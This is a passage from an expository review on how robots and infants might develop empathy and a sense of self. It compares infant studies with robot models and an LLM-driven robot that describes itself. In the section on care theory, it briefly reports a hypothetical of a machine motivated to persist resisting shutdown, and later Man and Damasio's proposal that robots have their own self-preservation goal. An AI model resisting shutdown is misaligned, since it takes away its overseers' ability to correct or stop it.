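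Mohamed and colleagues apply a similar idea to games in which agents share work, such as cleaning a river so that apples grow. Each agent learns to predict its own reward and uses this model to judge how well the others are doing. In two of the three games, the best of these agents matched agents that could see everyone's true rewards. In their main experiments, however, all the agents found the same things rewarding. If their rewards differ, an agent estimates what it would have received in the other's place, so a robot that ran best in the heat might conclude that a feverish child was doing well.

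Giving the helper a partner with different needs would be a good test of the self–other distinction. The helper might need food and its partner warmth, with both using the same expression for distress. A helper that only projected its own state would bring food, while one that had learned that the distress belonged to somebody else, with another kind of body, would bring a blanket.

### Could an agent learn to care?

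The coupling weight matters most for development, and Yoshida and Man set it at 0.5 before the agents met. An agent that could adjust the weight to lower its own drive would do best to set it to zero, because the Partner's drive is never negative and any positive weight can only add to the Possessor's. People sometimes deal with another's suffering in a similar way, by looking away. A learned coupling would have to come from something other than lowering the agent's own drive.

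Concern for others could plausibly develop through exchanges between infants and caregivers, because an infant's comfort depends on its caregiver's condition. An infant might come to associate signs of its caregiver's distress with its own discomfort, much as the robots in the previous section linked expressions to internal states. An experiment to test this would have to start with a weight of zero and no reward for helping. The weight should then rise with a responsive caregiver, but not with one that gives the same amount of food and comfort at times unrelated to the infant's needs. It should also be higher for the responsive caregiver than for an equally familiar stranger. Finally, the agent should keep helping after it has learned to feed itself, even when helping leaves it worse off, since until then it may only be protecting its food supply.

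Researchers do not seem to have shown yet that sharing another's state makes an agent help. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), an "altruistic" agent acts to give another agent more influence over its own future, but the designer specifies which agent should benefit. Mohamed and colleagues' agents learn to estimate how others are doing, but the designers decide how much that should matter to them.

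Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, also fix the weight, and their results suggest why it should be able to change. Their agents play a repeated game in which each player either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. The agent values an outcome as

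(1 − λ) × own points + λ × partner's points

When λ, the weight an agent gave its partner's payoff, was zero, agents that learned to predict their partners still did not cooperate. When λ was 0.6, an agent facing a constant defector valued cooperation at 0.6 × 5 = 3 and defection at 1. It therefore cooperated almost every time and earned almost nothing, even though it predicted the defections almost perfectly.

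Foresight can partly substitute for concern. With λ at 0.3 and a partner that copied its previous move, an agent cooperated in 47 per cent of rounds when it planned one round ahead and in 95 per cent when it planned two ahead. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, base a theory of care on this kind of long-term interest. They argue that a vulnerable agent in an unpredictable world should try to keep its options open. Other agents can widen those options, so the agent benefits from protecting them. Since the agent controls even its own body imperfectly, it might come to treat a reliable partner as part of itself. The group, which again includes Damasio, acknowledges that a machine motivated to persist might resist being shut down.

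The theory offers a source for the coupling, but they have not tested it. They cite Yoshida and Man's result as the most direct support, though in that work the programmers extended the agent's boundaries. They also cite a simulation in which an agent with no explicit goal of helping gave up some of its own freedom so that a pet could move about. The agent did this when its representation included the pet's states, which again leaves open how an agent would learn whose states to include. An agent that protects others because they are useful might also stop when they are no longer useful, and an infant's caregiver would eventually stop being useful.

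Albarracin and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn concern slowly over development from the results of many interactions. They are working on a version in which the agent's own resources regulate λ. Such an agent could become less generous when it was short of food, which would protect it from exploitation. It would still need a history with a particular partner to have a reason to care about that partner.

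## Do human infants develop in the order the robots assume?

In Asada's sequence, an infant or robot at first does not distinguish itself from its caregiver, and empathy appears as it begins to do so. Both ideas predate Asada's work. *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior* recounts that psychoanalysts such as Freud and Donald Winnicott thought infants begin life with a blurred boundary between themselves and others. From the 1970s, the psychologist Martin Hoffman argued that children cannot feel concern for someone else until they are aware of themselves, at about a year and a half. Psychologists have since tested both ideas on infants, some only hours old.

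### A stranger's finger and the baby's own hand

A newborn that feels a touch on its cheek often turns towards the touch with an open mouth. This reflex, called rooting, helps it find the breast. In *Differential rooting response by neonates*, Rochat and Hespos (1997) observed how five newborns and eleven four-week-olds responded when their own hand happened to touch their cheek and when the experimenter's finger touched it. Infants that could not tell the two kinds of touch apart should have rooted about equally often to both.

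The newborns rooted significantly more to the finger. *An interdisciplinary overview of developmental indices and behavioral measures* puts the difference at almost three to one, but omits that the four-week-olds rooted more to their own hands. Rochat and Hespos suggest that older infants have learned more and have new goals. A four-week-old might, for instance, bring its hand to its face to suck it.

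*The Emergence of Self‐Awareness in Preterm Infants* (Touraton, Lejeune and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on 27 infants born early, who were about a month old on average. A paediatrician either tapped the corner of the infant's mouth with a fingertip or guided the infant's own hand there and slid it along the cheek. The infants opened their mouths or put out their tongues 36 per cent of the time with their own hands and 25 per cent with the fingertip, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Three other measures showed no reliable difference.

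Because the paediatrician supplied much of the movement, these infants may have recognised double touch without giving a motor command. But a hand sliding along the cheek is a longer and broader touch than a tap, which could explain the difference. Touraton and colleagues also added infants after the first 19 gave a result close to the significance threshold, which makes a chance finding more likely.

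They still took the result as a sign of early self-awareness. If more rooting to the finger and more response to the hand both count as evidence of a self, almost any difference between the two responses would count. The experiments support the narrower claim that very young infants respond differently to the two kinds of touch. This ability may begin before birth. From as early as 19 weeks, foetuses open their mouths before their hands reach them, and according to *How to grow a self*, twin foetuses touch themselves, each other and the wall of the womb in different ways.

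Rochat (2019), in *Self-Unity as Ground Zero of Learning and Development*, concludes from evidence of this kind that newborns sense their bodies as organised wholes, separate from other things. He also cites an experiment in which infants of 2 to 11 weeks pulled their heads back from an expanding shadow that seemed about to hit them, but not from one that would miss. He thinks infants could not learn as fast as they do without this early sense of their bodies. *Self-Consciousness as a Construction All the Way Down* is more cautious, and argues that young infants are agents but do not yet know it. They perceive their bodies in fragments, and do not combine these into a body they can recognise as their own until the second year.

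The robot G1 distinguished its own body from another with over 99 per cent accuracy, and we need not suppose that it was aware of having a body. A nervous system could likewise tell the body's own touch from someone else's without any sense of self. This ability still counts against the idea that infants start out unable to make the distinction at all.

### Seeing a touch and feeling it

Filippetti, Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *Body Perception in Newborns*, asked whether newborns connect what they feel on their own faces with what they see on a face like theirs. They tested 40 infants between 12 and 103 hours old. Each sat on an experimenter's lap facing a screen, which showed a paintbrush stroking a five-month-old's cheek every ten seconds. A second experimenter stroked the newborn's cheek, either at the same moment or five seconds out of sync. Half the newborns saw the face upright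 and half saw it upside down.

| Face on the screen | Looking time, strokes together | Looking time, strokes out of step |
|---|---|---|
| Upright | 55 seconds | 39 seconds |
| Upside down | 41 seconds | 46 seconds |

Only the difference for the upright face was significant, so the newborns did not simply like events that happen together. Filippetti and colleagues suggest that the match mattered because an upright face related to the infant's own body. *Body perception in newborns: sensitivity to spatial congruency*, their follow-up with 20 newborns, found that infants also preferred to see the touch in the same place they felt it.

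Another explanation is that newborns process upright faces better and so noticed the match more easily. Showing them an upright face that could hardly be theirs, such as an adult's, would help to decide between the explanations. Filippetti and colleagues also say they do not know whether the newborns took the face on the screen for their own.

If they did, they were wrong, because the face belonged to another child. Adults who watch someone else's face being stroked in time with their own come to see that face as slightly more like theirs. Sensitivity to synchrony could help a baby find out which body is its own, but it could therefore also lead the baby to confuse its body with someone else's. This is close to what Asada expects of synchrony.

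M3-Neony's blurred vision hid the experimenter's delay of two to three seconds. Newborns noticed a delay of five seconds, but Kollakowski, Pletti and Paulus (2025) point out in *Maternal Interaction Relates to Neural Processing...* that three seconds may be close to the limit for infants in their first six months. A baby may know by touch whose hand is on its cheek and still not notice by sight that its mother waved after it did. The blurred-vision model requires only that the baby miss the delay by sight.

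Emotional contagion does not require infants to confuse themselves with others either. Newborns often cry when they hear another newborn cry, but they respond differently to recordings of their own cries and those of other babies. This is evidence against the older theory that they cannot tell whose distress they are hearing. They may be able to tell the difference but not use it when someone else's crying upsets them.

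### Concern before self-recognition

Hoffman had a good reason for thinking that empathy develops only after self-awareness. *The emergence of human prosociality* explains that a child who shares another person's distress without knowing its source will treat it as their own and try to escape it. To help, the child has to understand that the distress is the other person's.

Psychologists usually test for this kind of self-awareness by secretly putting a mark on a child's face and placing the child in front of a mirror. Children pass if they touch the mark on their own faces. In Western countries, about half of children pass by 18 months and almost all by 24, according to Southgate (2026), in *How does the developing mind construct a self?*

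Doris Bischof-Köhler showed toddlers an adult playmate who became upset when a teddy bear lost an arm. Nearly all the toddlers who tried to help recognised themselves in a mirror. Carolyn Zahn-Waxler and colleagues found a similar link in 1992, using mothers' reports from home and strangers who pretended to be in pain. In *When do children begin to care for others?* (2024), Paulus, Becher and colleagues describe that study as influential. The evidence links self-recognition more clearly to helping than to concern. *Lifespan differences in emotional contagion while watching emotion-eliciting videos* cites one study that found a link with concern when mothers answered a questionnaire about self-recognition, and others that found none when the children themselves were tested.

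Most researchers who accepted Hoffman's theory began their studies in children's second year, so they could not have found concern earlier. In *Caring babies*, Davidov, Paz and colleagues (2020) started with 165 Israeli infants aged three months and visited them again at 6, 12 and 18 months. At each visit, the mother pretended to hurt her finger and an experimenter pretended to hurt her knee, each for a minute. The infants also watched a video of a crying baby. Coders rated concern from 0 to 3, mainly from facial expressions such as a serious look or a furrowed brow directed at the person in distress.

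Some infants showed concern at three months. Ratings of concern rose only modestly with age, while helping increased rapidly during the second year. Infants who showed more concern early on tended to help more at 18 months. Davidov and colleagues conclude that an infant needs only an implicit distinction between self and other to care about someone else, not the ability to recognise itself. They cite Rochat and Hespos's study of newborns as evidence of this implicit distinction.

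Paulus and colleagues object that a furrowed brow could equally mean surprise, and that a sad face could be emotional contagion. They followed 127 infants from 6 to 18 months and compared their responses to another person's pain with their responses to an experimenter who laughed. These responses differed little and inconsistently in the first year, and clear differences appeared only in the second. At six months, infants who scored higher on concern were also more distressed themselves. In the second year, concern was related to self-recognition and to the mother's sensitivity.

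Comforting is harder to mistake for surprise. Vreden, Buryn-Weitzel and colleagues (2025), in *Early empathy development*, looked for comforting in 44 infants from villages in Uganda and 49 from in and around York, England. The mother pretended to hurt herself, then either acted as if in pain or stayed neutral and ignored the child. The table gives the percentage of infants who showed each response.

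| Response to the mother | Uganda, pain | Uganda, neutral | UK, pain | UK, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned face at 9 months | 37% | 3% | 25% | 5% |
| Comforting at 9 months | 16% | 0% | 9% | 2% |
| Concerned face at 18 months | 54% | 0% | 43% | 0% |
| Comforting at 18 months | 37% | 3% | 25% | 5% |

At nine months, ten infants across the two countries comforted a mother in pain, for example by patting her or handing her a toy, and one comforted a neutral mother. Ten is a small number, and a baby who pats its mother may want comfort itself, but nine months is long before most children pass the mirror test. The study did not include a laughing mother for comparison, so Paulus and colleagues' objection could still apply to the infants' concerned faces.

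Together, these studies make it unlikely that self-recognition triggers concern. Even Paulus and colleagues describe concern as growing gradually. Helping does become much more common in the second year, but so does walking, and a three-month-old who cared deeply about its mother's hurt knee would be physically unable to help. Asada's sequence fits this evidence better than Hoffman's because it puts both kinds of empathy in the period when the infant is still separating itself from its caregiver.

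### What a mirror measures

Passing the mirror test is associated with differences in memory. Southgate's group found that 18-month-olds who recognised themselves were better at remembering objects assigned to them, while those who did not were better at remembering objects assigned to someone else. General cognitive development did not explain the difference. But a child who fails the test may still have a self, as the case of Damasio's patient Emily suggests.

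Infants in several non-Western societies pass later than Western infants. Southgate points out that some of these groups, including ones studied in Vanuatu and Congo, also differ in how much eye contact infants have with caregivers. In one study, infants who had more eye contact at three months were more likely to recognise themselves at 18 to 20 months.

She proposes a mechanism for this. When someone looks straight at an infant, its heart rate changes. The infant cannot yet predict the change, so it notices the bodily feeling and comes to associate it with being looked at. Towards the end of the first year, infants also learn that when people look, they look at something. An infant who meets its mother's eyes therefore expects her gaze to have a target, and the bodily feeling serves as that target. This gives the infant a first, minimal concept of itself as the thing she is looking at.

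Each step has some support. For example, infants can tell a shape that bounces in time with their own heartbeat from one that does not. But nobody has shown the whole chain in one group of children. Children born blind also develop a concept of themselves, so eye contact cannot be essential. Southgate allows for this by noting that touch and the way adults talk to babies affect the heart in ways similar to eye contact.

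If self-recognition comes later in some places, Hoffman's theory implies that concern for others should come later there too. The Ugandan infants comforted their mothers at least as often as the British infants did, which does not suggest a delay. To test this properly, researchers would have to give the same children both the mirror test and the comforting task.

### Are the links behind empathy inborn?

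An ability that appears early may still be learned. De Waal and Stephanie Preston hold that people inherit a tendency to match others' emotions, because it made their ancestors better parents and group members. Newborn imitation has been important evidence for this view. In 1977 Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that newborns copied facial gestures such as sticking out the tongue. Newborns have never seen their own faces, so if they really imitate, something inborn must connect the sight of a tongue with the feeling of moving their own.

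*Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans* (Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues, 2016) reports the largest test so far. The researchers showed more than 100 infants 11 gestures at one, three, six and nine weeks of age. They compared how often infants made each gesture after seeing it and after seeing the others, because a baby that sticks out its tongue at anything interesting would look like an imitator if experimenters showed it only tongues. The infants were just as likely to make a gesture after seeing a different one as after seeing the same one.

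Meltzoff and colleagues reanalysed the data and argued that the infants had imitated tongue protrusion after all, but Oostenbroek and colleagues disputed this. Rochat still lists newborn imitation among the signs of an early sense of the body, but calls it controversial. Even if newborns do imitate tongue protrusion, one gesture is weak evidence for an inborn ability to match other people's faces, let alone their feelings.

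Contagious crying is a reliable finding, but Heyes thinks newborns learn it in their first hours from hearing themselves cry. This would explain why they cry more at another newborn's cries than at those of an older infant, which sound less like their own. If contagious crying were an inborn adaptation for empathy, there would be no obvious reason for the weaker response to older infants.

On this account, newborns should be most upset by recordings of their own cries. One study found this and another found the reverse. Heyes thinks the babies in the second study had got used to their cries, which had been recorded only 30 seconds earlier. That is plausible, but the prediction remains poorly tested. Learning would also have to be very fast, since researchers have found contagious crying within three days of birth. Babies who have hardly cried yet should be less susceptible to contagious crying,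 so they would be the best ones to test.

Heyes reports that the children of depressed mothers experience less mirroring and are less empathic, which fits her theory, but these children also share their mothers' genes. She accepts that genes contribute to differences in empathy between people. But twin studies use measures that mix emotional contagion with understanding and other abilities, so they cannot show whether genes produce the match between another person's emotion and one's own.

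If she is right, some of the robot models fare better than others.

| Model | Where the match comes from | If the links are learned |
|---|---|---|
| Watanabe and colleagues' robot | A caregiver copies the robot's face | Survives |
| MEI | A caregiver's tone of voice accompanies the robot's states | Survives |
| M3-Neony | The robot sees gestures while making its own | Survives for gestures |
| Yoshida and Man's decoder | The agent observes its own expression | Survives for voices but not faces |
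| Yoshida and Man's coupled drives | The programmer adds the partner's need | Leaves the link unexplained |
| Asada's "like me" stage | The infant treats others' actions as its own | Needs a learned basis |

The decoder is a good model of how a baby might learn from its own crying, but not of how it might learn from its own face. De Waal's Russian doll model could still describe how the forms of empathy build on one another, as long as the contagion at its centre is learned. However, this does not show that either model is true of infants.

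### Does the most basic self need other people?

Philosophers use the term "minimal self" to mean being the immediate subject of an experience, without memories, plans or any thought about oneself. A baby who feels hungry would have a minimal self even if it didn't know that it was the one who was hungry. The robots in this field get comfort, food and training from caregivers, so it matters whether a minimal self could develop through care or must exist beforehand.

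Aikaterini Fotopoulou and Manos Tsakiris argued in 2017 that caregivers help to form an infant's most basic sense of itself. A newborn cannot feed or warm itself, so most of the changes that bring its body back into balance come through someone else. A cold baby, for example, gets warmer because its mother picks it up. The baby's brain learns to predict its internal states from these changes, and Fotopoulou and Tsakiris think the feeling that a state is one's own grows out of those predictions. Anna Ciaunica and Fotopoulou add that touch is especially important because it gives the infant information about its own body while another person is acting on it.

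Dan Zahavi holds that first-person experience comes before social contact. In his view, every experience is by nature an experience for someone. A caregiver can soothe a hungry baby only because hunger already feels bad to the baby. If the minimal self came from care, a newborn that nobody had yet held would have no experiences.

Ciaunica's work suggests a reply: no infant starts out alone. Every baby has spent months inside another person's body, which kept it warm and fed. Someone on Zahavi's side could answer that this shows only that the infant depends on its mother. The infant also depends on oxygen to have experiences, but oxygen is not part of being a subject.

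The two sides also seem to be explaining different things. Fotopoulou and Tsakiris are concerned with how a body comes to feel like one's own, which could happen gradually and depend on learning. Zahavi is concerned with the existence of any subject at all. Care could shape how the body feels to an infant who is already a subject. Some researchers want to go further, and *Development of interoception* (2026) gives the caregiver "a constitutive role" in the infant's bodily self. An engineer could try to meet Fotopoulou and Tsakiris's conditions with a robot that learns to predict its internal states while someone else regulates them. On Zahavi's view, no amount of care would make that robot a subject if it had no experiences.

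Kollakowski and colleagues tried to test whether care shapes the bodily self in infants. They filmed 118 mothers playing with their five-month-olds and measured how sensitive the mothers were, how much they touched their infants and how promptly they responded. In a later session, each infant watched video of its own face while an experimenter stroked its cheek. The video was either live or delayed by three seconds. Light sensors on the head measured activity in a brain region associated with processing the self. The researchers expected infants who received more care to respond more strongly to the live video than to the delayed one.

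In fact, the infants responded more to the late picture, and this difference was smaller in those whose mothers were more sensitive or touched them more. How promptly the mothers responded made no difference, and gentle, affectionate touch had no effect beyond that of touch in general. Kollakowski and colleagues suggest that the late picture violated the infants' expectations, and that infants used to a lot of touch accept a looser match between what they see and what they feel. They also wonder whether a less distinct self might help infants of this age learn from other people's actions. They cite a study in which insecurely attached children recognised themselves in a mirror earlier than securely attached children.

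These explanations came after the result, and the final analysis included only about 41 infants. The study did not assign mothers to give more or less care, so it cannot show that care caused the difference. If the finding holds up, it suggests that close care makes the boundary between self and other less sharp at five months, whereas most of the theories Kollakowski and colleagues set out to test predict that close care makes it sharper.

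## Have robots built a self in Damasio's three stages?

Damasio's theory starts from the fact that a newborn's body can get cold and hungry. No robot or simulation in this field has all three of his layers, and nobody seems to have shown one layer developing from another in a machine. Several systems have part of a layer, and testing for each layer separately makes it easier to say which part.

### A test for each layer

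A robot passes the test for a protoself if it combines readings of its own condition into one map and uses the map to keep itself working. A battery gauge alone is not enough. *Interoceptive machine framework* (Candia-Rivera, 2026) distinguishes internal variables that steer behaviour from those that are only reported, which it calls passive telemetry. The robot must estimate its own state accurately over time, and its behaviour must keep that state within a workable range despite disturbances. The variables must also act together, so that a hot motor and a low battery might lead to a different choice than either would alone. This is a fairly low standard for a living thing, since on Krauss and Maier's reading of Damasio every animal has a protoself.

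To have a core self, a robot must represent how an object or person is changing its internal state. Pulling its hand off a hot plate is not enough, because a temperature sensor wired to a motor could produce that reaction. The robot would have to connect its state before the contact, the plate, and its state afterwards, and then use that connection, for instance by pushing the plate away.

To have an autobiographical self, a system must attribute its memories to itself and use them in its choices. William James wrote that to remember an event, a person must place it in their own past as well as date it. Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, add that such memories must guide decisions together with the system's present beliefs and goals. They do not consider a fluent life story sufficient, because a program could recite one without using it to make decisions.

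The claim that a self develops in stages also needs evidence that the later layer grows out of the earlier one and fails without it, while the earlier layer survives without the later one. Yoshizawa and Kanai define a self by what the system holds now and how it uses it, whatever its history. By their definition, a system could hold memories as its own even if an engineer had invented them and loaded them in. A robot could therefore pass the autobiographical test as soon as someone first switched it on, without having developed at all.

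### Robots with something to regulate

The comfort-seeking Nao robot has internal variables that steer its behaviour, but its arousal follows novelty rather than anything the robot needs to keep running. If arousal stayed at its maximum for an hour, the robot would keep looking for a face and come to no harm. Under Candia-Rivera's definition, uncertainty and prediction error can count as internal signals, because the definition depends on what a variable does, not where it comes from. But the variable has to indicate how close the system is to failing, and arousal does not. Hiolle's later "toddler" robot had a need for food, which is a better model of a bodily need.

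In Damasio's account, a core self is made in pulses, each concerning one object and how it is changing the organism at that moment. The closest thing to that relation in these robots is the Nao's estimate of its caregiver's responsiveness, which reflected how somebody was affecting the robot. But the estimate was a single number averaged over many exchanges, and it did not record who had come or how the robot's state had changed.

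MEI, the robot that learned from voices, has a stronger claim to a protoself because its "gut feeling" came from its battery and motors, and a robot with a flat battery stops working. But its map had only two values. Linking voices to those values falls short of a core self, because a voice did not change the battery and the robot had no representation of anything changing it.

In Yoshida and Man's simulations, an agent's survival depends on its energy, although the map consists of a single quantity. The reward measures a change in the agent's state but does not identify its cause, and the agent receives the reward only during training. A trained agent must have learned in some form that food brings relief, but the program does not represent that relation separately.

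Tsubamoto and Horii's simulated infant comes closer than any of these to the structure Damasio described. It chose actions using a joint estimate of its energy and temperature and learned how each action changed them, so it has a state before, a cause and a state after. But the cause is always an action the pair has agreed on, not an object or person the infant perceives, and nothing marks the infant's estimate as its own.

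Asada's developmental sequence starts with rhythmic interaction with objects rather than with the body's interior, so a robot with no needs could in principle complete it. His later hypothesis about pain starts much closer to Damasio's protoself, but work on it has so far produced only a touch sensor.

### A body that can come to harm

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, objected that engineers usually define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. They argued that an intelligent agent should have its own goal of preserving itself, as living things do.

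Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains how Man and Damasio hoped to achieve this. People keep today's robots at the right temperature and supply them with power, so the robots have no use for feelings that warn of trouble. Man and Damasio proposed bodies made of soft materials full of sensors. Such a robot could detect a cut in its skin that threatened the parts underneath, and start a repair. Deep learning would connect these internal conditions with what the robot saw and heard, much as it can learn which lip movements go with which sounds. A robot concerned with its own survival might find solutions that nobody had programmed.

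The soft body would give a protoself something to map, and a core self could be built from the learned connections between external events and internal conditions. The plan does not cover how a robot would acquire an autobiographical self, or whether it would have to acquire the stages in order.

Man and Damasio wrote that robots do not represent their internal state in a way that would let them "experience that state in a mental space", and they offered a strategy only for an "artificial equivalent of feeling". They assumed a robot that could already feel when they argued that empathy would make such robots safe. Engineers can build a representation of an internal state and check that it works, but none of the tests above would show whether the robot experienced anything.

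Man's later simulations with Yoshida kept the idea of vulnerability but replaced the soft body with an energy level. The experiments could then be run thousands of times, but they left out most of the body that a self could map.

### Two robots with a past

Robots with long-term memories of their own activities have existed for more than a decade. In *The Role of Autobiographical Memory in the Development of a Robot Self*, Pointeau and Dominey (2017) reviewed their group's work with one iCub robot. It began recording its experience continuously in November 2012, and by May 2016 its database held 18,838 entries, covering 21 people or other agents, 34 objects and 34 kinds of action.

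Before and after each action, the robot recorded which objects were present and their position, size and colour. It also recorded who had done what, and when. A second program searched these records for regularities. If people kept saying "east" when an object ended up in one part of the table, the program learned what "east" meant. By comparing the records from before and after an action, it learned what the action required and what it achieved.

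With this knowledge, the robot could simulate an action in advance and notice if the real result was different. It also watched a person make legal moves in a puzzle like the Tower of Hanoi, with the pieces side by side instead of stacked, and learned the rules from them. A standard planning program then used those rules to solve new versions of the puzzle.

This goes some way towards meeting the autobiographical test, since past events affected what the robot did. But in the puzzle, the robot planned its moves from rules it had learned by watching somebody else, so it made no difference whose past the rules came from. The robot's own history did matter when people asked about the entries. In one series of experiments, a Nao with the same memory system learned to help repair an electronic circuit board. It could say when it had first learned the repair (13 March 2014), who had been there,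 and how many times it had performed one action, holding (282).

The robot had no underlying affective layer. Like Damasio's second-order map, the snapshots compare before and after, but they compare the positions of toys on a table, not the condition of the robot. Pointeau and Dominey built on Neisser's kinds of self, which do not require a map of the body's interior. They did borrow Damasio's theory of how the brain ties together the different parts of a memory. After training, the word "scissors" could call up the hand position from the game of rock, paper, scissors and an image of the hand. This is a map of posture, which does not depend on the robot's internal condition, such as its battery level. Pointeau and Dominey acknowledged that the robot lacked the reflective ability to reason about itself as the system doing the reasoning.

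DAC-h3 (Moulin-Frier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017), also built for the iCub, is the architecture that comes closest to putting a memory on top of a system of drives. Its bottom layer is the robot's body. Above that, in order, are a layer of drives, a layer that learns about objects and people, and a layer for plans and autobiographical memory. The theory behind DAC-h3 starts from bodily needs such as blood sugar, so its resemblance to Damasio's is more than superficial.

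The drives in this robot were different, however. One made it acquire knowledge and the other made it express what it knew, and Moulin-Frier and colleagues state that neither reflected a biological need. In a test with three objects on a table, each drive began at 0.5 and triggered an action when it fell below 0.25. At the medium setting, the drive for acquiring knowledge fell by

0.01 × number of unknown objects

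every second. With all three objects unknown, the robot would point at one and ask its name after about eight seconds. Once it knew all the names, this drive stopped falling. The iCub therefore behaved as if it were curious, but ignorance posed no threat to it.

DAC-h3 stored its drive levels and goals along with its actions, and used these records to answer when someone asked, "Why did you do that?" In one story it generated, a person gave the robot a toy because the robot wanted it. Unlike the older iCub memory, the record included some information about the robot's internal state as well as the scene. The robot could tell such stories only about certain parts of its history. Its actions followed plans that the programmers had written, so the autobiographical memory served mainly for conversation.

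The test also provides a little incidental evidence about whether the upper layers depend on the drives. Six people, two at each of three drive speeds, had to get the robot to help them rearrange the objects. At the slowest speed, one person finished very quickly although the robot had begun only one action on its own. The other took much longer. When a person gave an order, the program froze the drives until the robot had carried it out, and if the robot did not know an object's name, it could ask the person to point. The planning layer could evidently work with the drives slowed down or paused. Moulin-Frier and colleagues had switched off storytelling for this test, so it does not show whether the autobiographical memory would also have worked.

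In *Synthesizing the temporal self*, Prescott and Dominey (2024) reviewed this kind of work and called the existing systems "clearly partial". They think a step is missing between a self that exists only in the moment and one with a life story. Children aged about 18 months to three years seem to sense that they existed before now, although they cannot yet put past events in order. Prescott and Dominey call this the persistent self, and report that nobody had specifically modelled it in a robot.

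They also discuss a proposal by Anil Seth and Manos Tsakiris for where it might come from. Signals from inside the body, such as the heartbeat, are steadier and more rhythmic than signals from outside. A brain that tries to explain its own sensations could infer from this that something lasting is producing them. If that is right, an autobiographical self might develop from the body's internal signals after all, and a robot without such signals would lack what it needs to develop one.

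### A language model guesses what it is

Newer robots can produce an impressive description of themselves without going through these stages. In *Sensorimotor Self-Recognition in Multimodal Large Language Model–Driven Robots*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) connected Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that is now several generations old, to the sensors of a small wheeled robot. The model received a camera image, the distances to nearby obstacles, the robot's position, orientation, speed and acceleration, and a summary of its own earlier answers. The prompt avoided words such as "robot" and "sensor". At each step the model had to identify what kind of thing it was, estimate its size, and describe its movement and surroundings.

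Gemini 2.0 Flash first described itself as a "static sensing unit". It later settled on a mobile indoor robot that avoids obstacles, perhaps in a gym or warehouse. Another copy of the model scored the answers on a scale from 0 to 5.

| What the model had to describe | Average score with all sensors |
|---|---|
| What it was | 3.27 |
| Its size | 3.14 |
| How it moved | 3.37 |
| Its surroundings | 2.59 |

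Some scores are generous. The model's estimates of its length, height and width were wrong by 41 to 56 per cent, yet still scored more than 3 out of 5 on average. Without the camera, its score for identifying what it was fell to 1.66, and it usually identified itself as a drone. Without its earlier answers, its scores varied between 0 and 5. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that memory is essential for a stable description, which seems right.

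The claim that the robot recognised itself is harder to accept. An engineer elsewhere reading the same data could also have worked out that it came from a wheeled robot. The humanoid G1 had to pick out its own body from a scene that also contained another, but this model never had to choose between itself and anything else. The experimenters could have given it data from its own robot and from a similar one nearby, and asked which was its own. Even that test would require some way for the model to affect its robot, because a separate navigation program did all the driving and the model's memories influenced only its next description, not the robot's movements.

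The data also contained nothing about the robot's internal condition, such as its charge or motor temperature, so the description was not based on a protoself. A newer model would probably make better guesses from the same data, but the lower layers would still be missing.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues analysed statistically how the scores varied together. Identifying what it was seemed to help the model work out how it moved, with almost no effect the other way round. They say this reverses the human order, since infants learn about themselves by moving, and attribute the reversal to the model's vast knowledge from training. Without the camera, a model that described itself as a drone also described itself as flying, which fits the same pattern, but both mistakes could come directly from not seeing the floor. If training does explain the reversal, a machine can learn to describe itself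 in a way that no infant could learn to, so the description alone is no evidence of staged development.

### Needs without a story, and a story without needs

The next table applies the three tests to all these systems.

| System | Map of its internal state | How something is changing that state | Own memories used in choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort-seeking Nao | No, arousal follows novelty | One number for the caregiver's responsiveness | No |
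| MEI | Two states, from battery and motors | No | No |
| Yoshida and Man's agents | One energy level | Only as a reward in training | No |
| Tsubamoto and Horii's infant | Energy and temperature together | Yes, for its own set of actions | No |
| Asada's sequence | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Pointeau and Dominey's iCub | No, only posture | No, only changes in the scene | Partly, as general rules |
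| DAC-h3 | Two drives, both for knowledge | Partly, in stored drive levels | Mainly for conversation |
| Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' robot | No | No | For descriptions, not actions |

None of the systems combines lifelike needs with an autobiography. *Synthetic Emotions and Consciousness* (Borotschnig, 2025) helps explain how a system can have one without the other. Borotschnig asks whether engineers could give a machine something like emotions while avoiding the features that major theories connect with consciousness. As part of the answer, the paper describes four successive steps towards a machine that models itself.

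| Step | What the system has |
|---|---|
| Self-free | Needs and drives that steer its behaviour |
| Proto-self | Private information about its body that helps it control its movements |
| Episode-linked identity | A lasting label that connects events over time |
| Narrative self-model | Summaries of its own states, abilities or history |

Borotschnig's proto-self concerns posture and calibration, like the body model that the G1 learned, so it differs from Damasio's protoself. In Borotschnig's scheme, the needs that Damasio's protoself maps belong a step lower, in systems with no self.

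The comfort robot and the coupled agents are on the bottom step. The iCub's database of who did what and when has the label that connects events. The language-model robot has a top-step feature, summaries of itself that the program feeds back to it, but none of the needs at the bottom. Borotschnig ordered the steps by how much each design might raise the risk of consciousness. An engineer can add a feature from a higher step without the ones below, so a machine's place on the ladder does not show that it developed through the lower steps.

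Borotschnig's own example of a self-free system raises a difficulty for the core-self test. Imagine an agent in a crowd that needs both company and independence. After each action it stores the type of situation, its emotion-like state before and after, and how well the action worked. When a similar situation comes up, its memory returns a hint for each kind of behaviour:

hint = sum of (similarity weight × success × how strongly that episode favoured the behaviour)

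Suppose it finds two equally similar episodes, each with a weight of 0.5. In one, the agent avoided people and this went well (a success of 0.8). In the other, it approached them and this went badly (a success of −0.5). If each episode fully favoured the behaviour the agent used in it, the hint is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for avoiding people and 0.5 × −0.5 = −0.25 for approaching them. The agent therefore tends to avoid the crowd. It has something like a hunch, but doesn't recall either event.

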